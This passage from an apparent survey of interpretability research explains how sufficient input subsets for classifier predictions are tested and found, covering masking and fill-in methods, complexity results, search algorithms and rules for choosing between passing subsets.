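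However, individual distances can be inaccurate even when the ranking is correct. F-Fidelity also limits how much of the input it hides, which makes it weaker evidence that a part is sufficient. With a limit of 10%, a test of ten words from a 100-word text would hide only ten of the other ninety at a time. Passing would show that the prediction holds when a few of the other words are hidden, but not that the ten words are enough on their own. The fine-tuned copy may also behave differently from the original model, a criticism that Hase and colleagues make of other specialised evaluation models.

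### Retraining on what the explanation selects

An older method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes an explanation method's top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls. When ROAR was introduced in 2019, many popular explanation methods appeared to do no better than choosing features at random. In 2026, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that the test was at fault.

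ROAR leaves useful information in the input after removal. Many explanation methods give negative scores to features that lower the probability of the target class, and ROAR removes those features last, even though they can still be informative about the class. Suppose two classes both have scores of 0, and a feature adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second. The first class's softmax probability falls from 0.50 to 0.27, even though the feature supports that class. When ROAR leaves such features in place, the new model can learn to rely on them, so its accuracy stays high and the explanation looks poor.

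Cai and colleagues therefore reverse the procedure. They keep the highest-ranked features, remove the rest and measure how well a model retrained on what is left performs, which tests sufficiency. In experiments on three small image datasets with 90% of the features removed, all three explanation methods looked worse than random under ROAR. The reversed test consistently ranked Integrated Gradients first. This method adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one, and the researchers had expected, on theoretical grounds, that it would do best.

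That expectation is weaker evidence than Zheng and colleagues' known order, because the theory might not hold for a particular model. In a larger test on ImageNet photographs, Integrated Gradients worked well for ResNet50 but was almost indistinguishable from random for the Swin Transformer, another image classifier. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the explanation method and suggest two causes, but the result alone does not rule out a problem with the test.

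Retraining also measures what a new model could learn from the features rather than what the original model uses. To limit this problem, Cai and colleagues propose freezing the model and adjusting only its final layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, this is 100 times faster than full retraining. But it still measures accuracy over a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether one candidate is sufficient for one prediction. A retrained model can also learn to infer the label from the shape of the mask, a form of encoding that F-Fidelity's random masks are meant to prevent.

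### Generating a realistic fill-in

Zhu and colleagues make the inputs more realistic instead of adapting the model to strange ones. Their method, FUD, keeps the most important pixels and regenerates the others with a *diffusion model*, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. After each step, FUD restores the kept pixels to their original values.

If only a cat's ears are left visible, an ordinary image generator might fill in the rest of the cat. The ears would then pass the sufficiency test because the generator had added the missing evidence. To prevent this, the later steps of FUD also use the gradient of the classifier under test to push the image away from the target class.

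Zhu and colleagues tested FUD on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured how well a detector could tell masked images from ordinary ones, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For ResNet-50, the detector scored 0.90 when the hidden pixels were black and 0.69 when FUD filled them. The classifier's confidence also fell more steadily as FUD replaced more of the image. On a scale where 1 means confidence fell at every step, the score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.22 to 0.69.

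These results show that the inputs are more realistic, but not that the distances are more accurate. A fill-in that closely resembles the pixels it replaces hides little, and FUD's images scored 0.75 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.27 for blacked-out images.

The result now depends on the generator and its training data. Cai and colleagues object that generative models give researchers less precise control over what they remove. With FUD, the result also depends on the classifier under test, which helps choose the fill-in. The fill-in is then neither a fair sample from the data nor a true worst case, so it is hard to say which claim a pass supports. FUD also takes a few seconds per image, while painting pixels black is almost instantaneous.

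### Switching off part of the model

*Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) avoids choosing a fill-in. The method works on convolutional networks, image classifiers in which each internal value, or *activation*, depends on a limited area of the picture. It sets the activations for the hidden areas to zero at several points in the network, so those areas cannot affect later layers. If nothing is hidden, the output is provably the same as the original model's.

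One of their examples shows how much the fill-in can matter. They searched for small sufficient subsets of a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, using several masking values and, separately, by switching off activations. The classifier labelled every resulting subset "ibex", but only the one found by switching off activations contained any part of the animal. The same happened with a platypus. People might prefer a subset that shows the animal, but this does not prove that the classifier relied on that subset in the full photograph.

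Changing the background gives better evidence. The researchers pasted each subset onto 100 plain backgrounds of different colours and counted how often the label stayed the same. Across three classifiers and three datasets, subsets from their method were on average 30–40% more robust than those from other methods. No single masking value was best in every case. When they used photographs of other things as backgrounds, the label stayed the same only about 20% of the time, even for subsets that kept at least 90% of the original confidence, because the background contained evidence for another class.

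The method requires the user to set a threshold for switching off activations at the edge of the candidate, because these depend on both visible and hidden pixels. Some information about the hidden pixels can therefore leak through. The method also requires access to the inside of the model, and the current version works only for convolutional networks. Later layers still receive unusual patterns of zeros, so the method may only move the problem of unfamiliar inputs inside the network.

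Researchers can also test the same subset on a second model, because a response to masking that is peculiar to one model should not carry over to another. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) fitted masks that kept 10% of each image's pixels. The masks preserved 58.8% of the target class's probability on the model used to fit them and 53.6% on a model with a different design. Random masks of the same size preserved 43.9% on the second model, so much of the preserved probability did not depend on choosing the right pixels.

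## How are small sufficient subsets found?

An input with *n* parts has $2^n$ subsets, because each part is either in or out. The ten-word film review has 1,024 subsets, few enough to test them all. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has about $10^{308}$, so researchers have to search for small sufficient subsets without testing every one.

### Minimal and minimum subsets

A sufficient subset is *minimal* if it contains no smaller sufficient subset, and *minimum* if the whole input contains no smaller sufficient subset. Every minimum subset is minimal, but a minimal subset may not be minimum. For example, in a review that contains "superb" and "never dull", the word "superb" might be sufficient alone, while "never dull" might be sufficient only with both words. Both subsets would then be minimal, but only "superb" would be minimum.

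A simple way to check that a subset is minimal is to drop each part in turn and see whether the rest still passes. This works if the test is *monotone*, meaning that adding parts to a passing subset never makes it fail, but sufficiency tests often aren't. The table, whose outputs are again invented, uses total variation distance from the original output, (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), with ε = 0.10.

| What the model sees | Output distribution | Distance | Result |
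|---|---|---|---|
| {drags, acting, superb} | (0.79, 0.14, 0.07) | 0.02 | Pass |
| {acting, superb} | (0.93, 0.05, 0.02) | 0.13 | Fail |
| {drags, superb} | (0.62, 0.20, 0.18) | 0.18 | Fail |
| {drags, acting} | (0.30, 0.32, 0.38) | 0.50 | Fail |
| {superb} | (0.78, 0.12, 0.10) | 0.05 | Pass |

The first subset fails if any one word is dropped, but "superb" alone passes, so the first subset is not minimal. Proving that a subset of *k* parts is minimal can therefore require testing all $2^k-1$ of its proper subsets, which is more than a million tests for 20 parts.

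The test is monotone when a subset has to pass for every possible fill-in. Adding a part to a passing subset fixes one more value and leaves fewer ways to fill in the rest, so the larger subset passes too. In that case, *k* tests are enough.

### How hard the search is

Bassan and colleagues prove how hard it is to find a minimum sufficient subset for neural networks with ReLU activations, a common design that sets negative internal values to zero. Their test for sufficiency requires only that the predicted label stay the same.

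| Values of the hidden parts | Finding a minimum subset |
|---|---|
| Fixed | NP-complete |
| Random | $NP^{PP}$-hard |
| Worst case | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

With fixed values, checking a subset takes one run of the model, and the hard part is choosing which subset to check. Finding a small sufficient subset is thought to be much harder with random or worst-case values, because even checking one subset is difficult. Random values require working out what share of the fill-ins keep the label, and worst-case values require showing that no fill-in changes it.

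When the other features are filled in at random, sampling can make it easier to check whether a subset is sufficient, but finding a small one is still hard. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, studied classifiers built from logic gates, with every fill-in equally likely. They left a gap between the probabilities that pass and those that fail, so that sampling could tell the two apart. Even then, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a subset within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the minimum size, for *d* features and any α between 0 and 1, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The entire input is at most *d* times as large as the smallest sufficient subset, so in the worst case efficient algorithms can guarantee little improvement over returning all of it.

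Settling for a minimal subset instead of a minimum one makes the search tractable only under some fill-in rules. *Unifying Formal Explanations* reviews earlier results for decision trees, which are among the simplest classifiers. If the label must stay the same under every fill-in, an efficient algorithm can find a minimal subset, although Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding a minimum one is NP-hard. If the label only has to stay the same with a given probability, Arenas and colleagues showed in 2022 that even finding a minimal subset is NP-hard.

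The 2026 paper extends this second result to neural networks and ensembles of trees, with fill-ins drawn from a fixed dataset. For minimum subsets, it proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any bounded approximation unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains only one example. If the score is instead averaged over all inputs, it is monotone, so removing features one at a time finds a minimal subset efficiently. However, that subset describes the model's general behaviour and does not explain a single prediction.

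All these results are for the worst case over possible models, so they don't predict how long a search will take on a particular model. They are also about keeping the predicted label, rather than keeping the output distribution within some distance. But with two classes, apart from ties, the label stays the same exactly when the output distribution is within a total variation distance of ½ from full confidence in that label, so a distance test is no easier in general.

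### Backward selection

The method in *What made you do this?*, by Carter and colleagues, starts from the full input and works down:

1. Mask each remaining part in turn, run the model, and note the probability of the target class.
2. Permanently mask the part whose loss leaves this probability highest.
3. Repeat until every part is masked, recording the order.
4. Starting from the fully masked input, restore the parts in reverse order until the probability reaches the threshold.

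The first round takes *n* runs, the next takes *n* − 1, and so on, for a total of $n(n+1)/2$. That is 55 runs for the ten-word review and 524,800 for a 32-by-32 image. The runs within a round don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can do many at once.

Removing any single part from the resulting subset always makes it fail. The next smaller subset on the path fails, and the method reached it by removing the part that did the least damage, so removing any other part would also fail. This is weaker than being minimal, because continuing past a failure can still lead to a smaller passing subset, as it did for the handwritten 9. In the film review, if we adapt the method to the original-output target in the table above, it goes from {drags, acting, superb} through the failing pair {acting, superb} to "superb", which passes.

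The guarantee is stronger for models whose output always rises with a weighted sum of the features. Carter and colleagues show that, for these models, the method finds a sufficient subset of the smallest possible size.

Removing parts from the full input one at a time can work better than building a subset up, because parts can matter in combination. Suppose a model responds to "never dull" but to neither word alone. A forward search has no reason to add either word first, since neither improves the result by itself. A backward search starts with both words, so the loss shows up when it removes one.

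The method can also find several explanations of one prediction. It masks the first subset, searches the remaining parts for another, and repeats until the parts left no longer reach the threshold. In the review that praises both the acting and the film, it could return "superb" and then "masterpiece". Masking all the subsets it finds always takes the model below the threshold, so together they are necessary for the decision.

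### Adding parts in order of importance

An approach that uses less compute ranks the parts by importance scores from a method such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, then adds them from the top until the test passes. After the ranking, this takes at most *n* runs.

The subset passes by construction, but it can contain unnecessary parts. Suppose a subset is sufficient only if it contains both words of "never dull" or both words of "worth seeing". If the ranking is "never", "worth", "dull", "seeing", the method selects the first three words, even though "worth" is unnecessary.

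Carter and colleagues compared such rankings with backward selection on beer reviews. Subsets built from the rankings had to be significantly larger to reach the threshold, and they included many more unimportant words. They often fell far short of the threshold when limited to the number of words that backward selection kept. In the protein-binding models, the backward-selection subsets also matched the known DNA patterns more closely, a comparison that doesn't rely on the sufficiency test.

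### Beam search

Backward selection keeps one partial solution at each step, whereas *beam search* keeps several and discards the weakest. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, use beam search to optimise the evaluation score directly. They ask why researchers who accept sufficiency as a measure of an explanation's quality design explanation methods on other principles and measure sufficiency only afterwards.

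Their search produces an order of importance for all the words instead of a single subset. Let $f$ be the probability of the target class, and let $x_{(l)}$ be the text reduced to its *l* most important words. For a text of *L* words, the sufficiency score is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x_{(l)})\big].$$

Comprehensiveness is the same kind of average, but with the *l* most important words removed. The search maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, so it doesn't optimise sufficiency alone:

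1. Start with an empty order.
2. Extend each order by every word it doesn't yet contain, and add up the terms of the score so far.
3. Keep the *B* best orders, where *B* is the beam size.
4. Repeat until the orders contain every word.

Beam search works here because the score has a separate term for each length, so an unfinished order has a partial score. Each extension needs two runs of the model, one with only the chosen words and one without them. For a sentence of $L$ words and a beam of width $B$, the total is up to $BL(L+1)$ runs, or 38,000 for 19 words and a beam of 100.

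Zhou and Shah tested the method on a model that classifies film-review sentences.

| Method | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, *B* = 100 | 0.020 | 0.740 | 4.37 |
| Beam search, *B* = 1 | 0.020 | 0.717 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.033 | 0.682 | 4.75 |
| Random order | 0.212 | 0.218 | |

A beam of 1 was already better than LIME on both measures and took less than a tenth of the time.

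A method should do well on the score it optimises, but it may do so by exploiting quirks of the score or the model. Zhou and Shah therefore ran further checks. They measured the share of words that must be removed before the label changes, which the search had not optimised. The share was 25% for the search and 28% for LIME. They also added random noise to the rankings, because an order that relied on flukes should break down quickly. On two measures, the search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods but remained the best.

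Zhou and Shah also trained models on data with random labels and inserted text that revealed the label, so they knew what the model had to use. When the inserted text was a word, beam search and LIME both found it every time. When sentences were inserted in only one class, beam search found 92% of the inserted words and LIME found 84%. When sentences were inserted in both classes, beam search found 67% and LIME found 72%. Zhou and Shah conclude that overfitting is slight at most, though their main tests used one model and one dataset.

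To get a subset for a particular ε, a researcher can add words from the top of the final order until the test passes. This subset may not be minimal.

### Fitting a soft mask

The methods above choose whole parts. A *soft mask* instead gives each part a visibility $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and mixes its real value $x_i$ with its fill-in value $z_i$:

$$\tilde{x}_i = m_i x_i + (1-m_i) z_i.$$

A program can then adjust all the visibilities at once by gradient descent. A typical loss for an image is

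$$-\ln p(\tilde{x}) + \lambda \sum_i m_i + \mu \sum_{i \sim j} |m_i - m_j|,$$

where the last sum covers neighbouring pixels. The weights λ (lambda) and μ (mu) set the strength of the penalties on size and roughness.

Leaving roughness aside, a step of gradient descent raises $m_i$ when

$$(x_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial \tilde{x}_i} > \lambda.$$

The left side estimates how much revealing the pixel would increase $\ln p$, so λ is the minimum estimated increase that justifies revealing a pixel.

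The roughness penalty favours connected regions. Away from the image's edges, a fully visible block of 5 by 5 pixels has 20 neighbouring pairs along its boundary, while 25 isolated pixels have 100. Without this penalty, the fit can select scattered pixels that happen to activate the model strongly. One way to detect such a mask is to test it on a second model.

Each step of fitting the mask takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, regardless of the number of pixels, but requires access to the model's gradients. The fitted mask can also leave pixels partly visible, with a value such as 0.3, so the researcher has to round every value to 0 or 1 to get a subset and then measure the distance again.

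The size of the subset found depends heavily on the penalties. In tests by Bassan and colleagues, a method of this kind kept 61% of the pixels on CIFAR-10 and 79% on ImageNet, far more than the few percent kept in the examples from Suhail and colleagues.

### Training a model to output its own subset

Bassan and colleagues avoid a separate search with *sufficient subset training*. They give the network a second output, with one value between 0 and 1 for each part of the input, and the parts with values of at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network processes each input twice, first in full and then with everything outside the subset masked. The loss has three terms:

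$$L = L_{pred} + \lambda L_{faith} + \xi L_{card}.$$

$L_{pred}$ is the usual classification loss on the full input, and $L_{faith}$ is the faithfulness loss described earlier. $L_{card}$, the sum of the values in the second output, penalises large subsets.

Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and tried several values of ξ. When ξ was close to 0, the subsets for handwritten digits stayed at about half the pixels. They think this is because half the pixels started with random values above 0.5, and training then did almost nothing to change the selection.

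The fill-in rule used in training strongly affects the subsets. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, where "faithfulness" is the share of test images that keep their label under the same kind of masking.

| Masking of the hidden pixels | Average subset size | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 50.8% | 89.77% |
| Random, within 0.12 of the original | 9.40% | 87.92% |
| Random, over the full range | 50.75% | 15.95% |
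| Worst-case attack, within 0.12 of the original | 12.99% | 90.43% |

The two small subsets come from rules that change each hidden pixel by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the picture remains recognisable. When the rules actually hid the pixels, the subsets covered half the image. When random values over the full range replaced the hidden pixels, half the image was not sufficient, and faithfulness was close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

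Bassan and colleagues also compared methods under the worst-case attack on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Average subset size | Faithfulness | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 0.87% | 84.64% | 195 |
| Anchors | 20.88% | 86.47% | 0.8 |
| Soft mask | 60.7% | 92.41% | 14.6 |
| Sufficient subset training | 12.99% | 90.43% | 0.00001 |

Sufficient subset training is by far the fastest method once the model is trained. Its faithfulness scores are harder to compare with those of the other methods, because they explained ordinary models, while its model was trained against the same attack. Part of its advantage over backward selection may come from the model's greater resistance to the attack rather than from better subsets.

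Training took 3,159 seconds instead of 477, and accuracy fell by 1.96 percentage points. On ImageNet it fell by 4.7 points. The subsets may also fail under a different fill-in rule. On handwritten digits, a model trained against attacks kept its label for 99% of attacked images, but for only 12% when the hidden pixels were set to zero. A developer therefore has to choose the fill-in rule before training. Like Counterfactual Training, the method cannot explain an existing model.

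### Certified search

A *verifier* is a program that can prove that no input in a given region produces a different label. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because a fill-in it didn't try might still change the label.

The standard search, *remove and verify*, goes through the *n* features once. It drops a feature if the verifier proves that the label stays the same without it, and otherwise keeps it. Because the test covers every fill-in in the region, adding features to a sufficient subset keeps it sufficient. This means *n* queries are enough to find a minimal subset, one from which no feature can be dropped. Its size depends on the order of removal, and finding the smallest sufficient subset can take exponentially many queries for an ordinary neural network.

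Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, avoid this cost by restricting the type of model. A *neural additive model* has a small network $f_i$ for each feature and adds up their outputs:

$$F(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

Suppose the model answers "yes" when $F(x)$ is at least 0. Let $\Delta_i$ be the most that hiding feature *i* could lower its term. Hidden features can't interact, so their worst cases simply add up, and a subset *S* is sufficient exactly when

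$$\sum_{i \notin S} \Delta_i \le F(x).$$

Hiding the features with the smallest $\Delta_i$ first keeps as few features as possible. Suppose $F(x) = 1.0$ and five features have $\Delta_i$ values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The last three add up to 0.9, which is less than 1.0, so those features can be hidden and the other two are enough. If remove and verify starts by hiding the feature with the value 0.9, it can't hide any other and keeps four. Both subsets are minimal, but the second is twice the size of the smallest possible.

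The algorithm narrows down each $\Delta_i$ with a verifier, which it can run for all features in parallel, until it can sort them. It then finds the cut-off by binary search over the sorted list, so the number of queries on the whole model grows only with log *n*. The table compares this algorithm with remove and verify, which took the features in order of the model's sensitivity to them.

| Dataset | Minimum subset | Time | Remove and verify | Time |
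|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features | 36 s | 16.3 features | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 133 s | 3.8 | 408 s |
| Home-equity loans (HELOC) | 5.6 | 318 s | 9.5 | 250 s |

The researchers also tried replacing each proof with a check on 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took five to seven seconds, but the verifier confirmed just 31% of the resulting subsets on the credit data and 25% on the loan data. The rest had looked sufficient only because the samples missed some values that break sufficiency.

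Additive models can't represent interactions, such as a debt that matters only when income is low. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, allow terms that depend on several features. They prove that even with a fixed limit on the number of features in each term, finding a minimum subset is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, as it is for general networks.

When terms interact, there are two ways to keep the search efficient. If the interactions are sparse, overlapping terms can be merged into small separate groups, and each group treated as a single term. Otherwise, the search can use a stricter test that lets two terms take different values for the same hidden feature. For example, suppose one term is −2 or 3 depending on a hidden feature, and the other is correspondingly 3 or −2. With a shared value the total is always 1, so the label cannot change, but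 the stricter test also considers −2 and −2, which total −4, and rejects the subset. Any subset that passes the stricter test is sufficient, but a smaller sufficient subset may exist.

When the hidden features could change by up to 0.1, the sparse method found smaller subsets on average than remove and verify on all nine datasets, and was faster on seven. For home-equity loans, it kept 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the two orders of removal. The stricter test gave the smallest average subset size on only four datasets. Increasing the number of features in a term to four made the sparse search much harder to complete.

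These methods are therefore currently limited mostly to small networks and tabular data. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

### Comparing the procedures

| Procedure | Cost for one input with *n* parts | Access needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | $n(n+1)/2$ runs | Output probabilities | Passes, and no single part can be dropped |
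| Ranking, then adding | The ranking plus up to *n* runs | Output probabilities, and gradients for some rankings | Passes |
| Beam search | Up to $Bn(n+1)$ runs | Output probabilities | None for the order, but a subset read from it passes |
| Soft mask | One forward and one backward pass per step | Gradients | None until rounded and tested again |
| Sufficient subset training | One run, after longer training | Control of training | None for an individual input |
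| Remove and verify | *n* verifier queries | The model's weights | Minimal, for every fill-in in the region |
| Additive-model search | About log *n* queries on the model, plus queries on its parts | The weights of an additive model | Minimum, for every fill-in in the region |

Some methods guarantee that the subset they return passes, provided that the full input passes. For the other methods, if the fill-in rule is fixed, running the model once on the final masked input shows whether the subset passes, but not whether it is minimal.

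Someone who can see only a model's outputs can reduce the number of model runs in backward selection by grouping parts of the input. Dividing a 32-by-32-pixel image into 2-by-2 squares lowers the number of runs from 524,800 to 32,896. The search then keeps or removes each square as a whole, so the subset may include pixels that the model doesn't need.

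## How does the test choose between candidate explanations?

With full confidence as the target and ε = 0.10, candidates B, which is {acting, superb}, and C, which adds "plot", both pass the sufficiency test for the film review. The test doesn't rank candidates that pass, so researchers add a rule for choosing which one to report.

| Rule | What the researcher fixes | What the rule returns |
|---|---|---|
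| Smallest passing subset | ε | The subset with the fewest parts whose distance is at most ε |
| Smallest distance | A maximum size | The subset within that size that comes closest to the target |
| Average distance | A range of sizes | The ranking of parts with the lowest average distance |
| Trade-off curve | Nothing | The smallest distance at every size |

### The smallest subset that passes

The most common rule is to report the smallest subset that passes. For the film review, the smallest passing subset among the candidates in the earlier tables depends on ε as follows.

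| ε (total variation from full confidence) | Smallest candidate that passes |
|---|---|
| 0.60 or more | The empty subset |
| From 0.22 up to 0.60 | A = {superb} |
| From 0.07 up to 0.22 | B = {acting, superb} |
| Below 0.07 | None |

The rule never chooses C, because B is both smaller and closer to the target. The full review passes when ε is 0.20 or higher, but the rule never chooses it either, because it is larger than B. Near a boundary, a tiny change in ε changes the explanation. The rule returns two words at 0.21 and one word at 0.22.

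The choice of target also affects which candidates the test can choose. When distance is measured from the original output, the test chooses A for ε from 0.05 up to 0.40, and below 0.05 only the full review passes. With this target, the test can't choose B or C at any ε, because A is smaller than both and closer to the original output.

*MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) applies the rule to models that recognise objects from clouds of 3D points. It divides each cloud into regions and looks for the smallest combination of regions that keeps the label with at least a given probability when patches from a bank of realistic shapes replace the others. Once a combination of *k* regions passes, the program considers only combinations of at most *k* − 1 regions, so if two combinations tie for the smallest size, it returns the one it tested first.

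When a combination fails, the program also discards all of its subsets. This saves many tests, but it is safe only if adding regions never breaks sufficiency, which Xing and Lagniez state as an assumption. They count the empty combination as a failure without testing it, so even a prediction the model would make by default gets an explanation of at least one region. Carter and colleagues return nothing in that case.

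### Comparing methods by the size of their subsets

Kelly and Chockler compare three ways of ranking pixels: ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM, which uses the network's hidden layers. For each ranking, they reveal pixels from the top until the classifier returns the original label. Every resulting subset passes, so they compare the subsets by size, reasoning that a more precise ranking includes fewer unnecessary pixels. The table gives averages over three datasets. The last column is for subsets that also had to be necessary and match the original confidence.

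| Ranking | Keeps the label | Also necessary, with matching confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 2,173 pixels (4%) | 53% |
| LIME | 7,037 pixels (14%) | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 2,561 pixels (5%) on ResNet50, 30,465 (61%) on Swin_t | 59% |

How ReX compares with LIME depends heavily on the requirement a subset has to meet. ReX's subsets are less than a third the size of LIME's when they only have to keep the label, but nearly the same size under the stricter requirement. Grad-CAM's very large subsets on Swin_t were also close to being necessary, so some of the extra pixels had an effect that the smaller subsets did not.

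Keeping the label is a weak requirement, so Kelly and Chockler also define *δ-confident* subsets, which must keep at least a fraction δ of the full image's confidence. The few pixels that preserve the label "washbasin" keep only about 7% of that confidence, so any δ above 0.07 rules them out. A larger subset that was both sufficient and necessary had a confidence of 0.757, compared with 0.6 for the full image, and bringing it back down to 0.6 required 82% of the image. A δ-confident subset can still be as fragile as the ladybug subset, whose label changed to "newt" when a few more pixels were added, because the threshold applies only to the subset itself and not to larger subsets that contain it.

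### Why size has to count

Choosing the subset with the smallest distance, regardless of its size, doesn't work. If the target is the original output, the full input always has the smallest possible distance, 0. If the target is full confidence, a smaller subset can have a smaller distance than the full input, as B does compared with the full review, but there is still no reason to leave out a part that reduces the distance even slightly.

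To see this in general, let $d(k)$ be the smallest distance that any subset of at most $k$ parts can reach:

$$d(k) = \min_{|S| \le k} D(p(x_S), q).$$

Every subset that a limit of $k$ allows is also available under a limit of $k+1$, so

$$d(0) \ge d(1) \ge \dots \ge d(n).$$

Allowing larger explanations can never increase the smallest achievable distance between the output distributions, so finding a short explanation requires either fixing its size or penalizing it.

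*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* sets a maximum size and chooses the set with the smallest distance within that limit. For the film review, a limit of one word gives A, and a limit of two or three words gives B. If the rule required *exactly* three words, it would have to choose C or another set of three, even though B has a smaller distance.

A fixed size makes it easy to compare methods, but the rule always returns a subset, even if none of that size is sufficient. With a limit of one word, it returns "superb" at a distance of 0.22, and the researcher still has to compare that distance with ε. A single limit also suits some inputs better than others. One word may be enough for a review containing "superb", but not for one containing "never dull".

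The alternative is to charge λ for each part and minimise

$$D(p(x_S), q) + \lambda |S|.$$

Soft masks use a penalty of this kind. For the film review, adding "superb" to an empty selection reduces the distance by 0.38, and then adding "acting" reduces it by another 0.15. The result is therefore B (both words) if λ is below 0.15, A ("superb" alone) if λ is between 0.15 and 0.38, and nothing if λ is above 0.38.

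A per-word penalty λ can skip subsets that the ε rule would return. Suppose the distance is 0.60 with every word hidden, 0.55 with only "never" or only "dull" shown, and 0.07 with both shown. Adding the first word is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.05, but then adding the second is worthwhile too, so no value of λ selects a single word. The ε rule would select one if ε were between 0.55 and 0.60. The penalty gives the more sensible result in this example because neither word means much alone. However, λ is harder to interpret than ε because it guarantees nothing about the model's confidence.

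### The whole trade-off curve

A plot of $d(k)$ against $k$ shows the results of both simpler rules. The size of the smallest passing subset is the first $k$ at which the curve is at or below ε, and the smallest distance at a fixed size is the height of the curve at that size.

Researchers rarely know the true curve, because computing it requires finding the best subset at every size. Instead, they rank the parts with an explanation method, add them from the highest ranked down, and plot the distances. Curves from different methods can cross, as in this invented example.

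| Words kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking X | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Ranking Y | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Y has the lower average, but it never reaches ε = 0.10, while X reaches it with three words. At ε = 0.25, Y needs one word and X needs three. If the average covered only three and four words, X would have the lower one. An average is convenient for ranking many methods, but the ranking can depend on the range of sizes it covers. *ERASER* averages over passages of 1% to 50% of the words, whereas Zhou and Shah's score covers every length from nothing to the full text.

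### Comparing like with like

Explanations with the same number of items can reveal different amounts of the input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. The top item could therefore contain one token, two tokens or many more, which would give phrases an advantage. To prevent this, the thesis counts the tokens in the top-ranked phrase pairs and uses the same number for the other explanations.

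Two models, two datasets and three ways of scoring importance gave 12 comparisons. Averaged over several sizes, phrase pairs preserved the label best in seven comparisons and single tokens in three. The thesis suggests that phrases do well because they are coherent pieces of text. When the test removed the selected tokens instead, phrase pairs never came first. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, both kinds of pairs struggled to preserve the label better than random tokens did, so the method that does best in a comparison may still give a poor explanation.

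The same problem affects "soft" sufficiency scores, which turn each word's importance into its chance of staying visible. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher scores overall keeps more words and so gets a better result. They study language models, and measure the Hellinger distance between the next-token distributions before and after masking. If $H_0$ is the distance with every word hidden and $H_S$ is the distance with the sampled words visible, the score is

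$$\max\left(0, \frac{H_0 - H_S}{H_0}\right),$$

so higher is better. The table shows some of their results for Llama, a language model, on a set of film reviews called IMDb.

| Method | Average number of words kept | Uncorrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
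| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second of the eight methods they tested, simply because they left so much of the review visible.

To correct for this, Huang and Chan choose the share of words to keep, π, and raise every importance score $s_i$ to a power α that gives the right average:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of words. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 keep about 1.1 of four words on average. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which keep 1.7. The order of the words doesn't change. The researchers repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

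The correction changes the ranking greatly. Random scores come last in all ten combinations of two language models and five datasets. Value Zeroing, which had the worst uncorrected score on IMDb, comes first on that dataset with one model and second with the other. No method is clearly best overall. For each model, seven of the nine methods in the corrected comparison have averages within 0.02 of each other.

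Most methods beat random scores only when they kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need that much context or the methods ranked the wrong words highest. Either way, the area under the whole curve is a poor measure of short explanations, and the results for small π are more useful for choosing one. The scores also summarize many randomly sampled subsets, so a good score doesn't show that any particular subset is sufficient.

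### When several subsets pass

Even with a well-chosen ε and a fair comparison of sizes, there can be many minimal sufficient subsets, though none can contain another. If a model answered "positive" whenever it saw any five of the film review's ten words, there would be 252 of them, all the same size.

Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *Minimal Sufficient Views*, look for several non-overlapping subsets of an image that each keep the predicted label. Like Carter and colleagues, they hide each subset they find and search the rest of the image for another. Their program saves time by removing whole regions instead of single pixels. It divides the image into 16 regions, hides the one whose removal changes the class's output least, and divides what is left into new regions. It repeats this until the next removal would change the label.

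For a picture that ResNet-101 classified as an Egyptian cat, the program found six subsets that each pass the test. One contained the right eye and the stripes on the face, another the left ear, and another the stripes on the body. When all six were hidden, the classifier labelled the picture as a kind of butterfly. A rule that picks the smallest subset would report only one of the six and leave out five others that work just as well.

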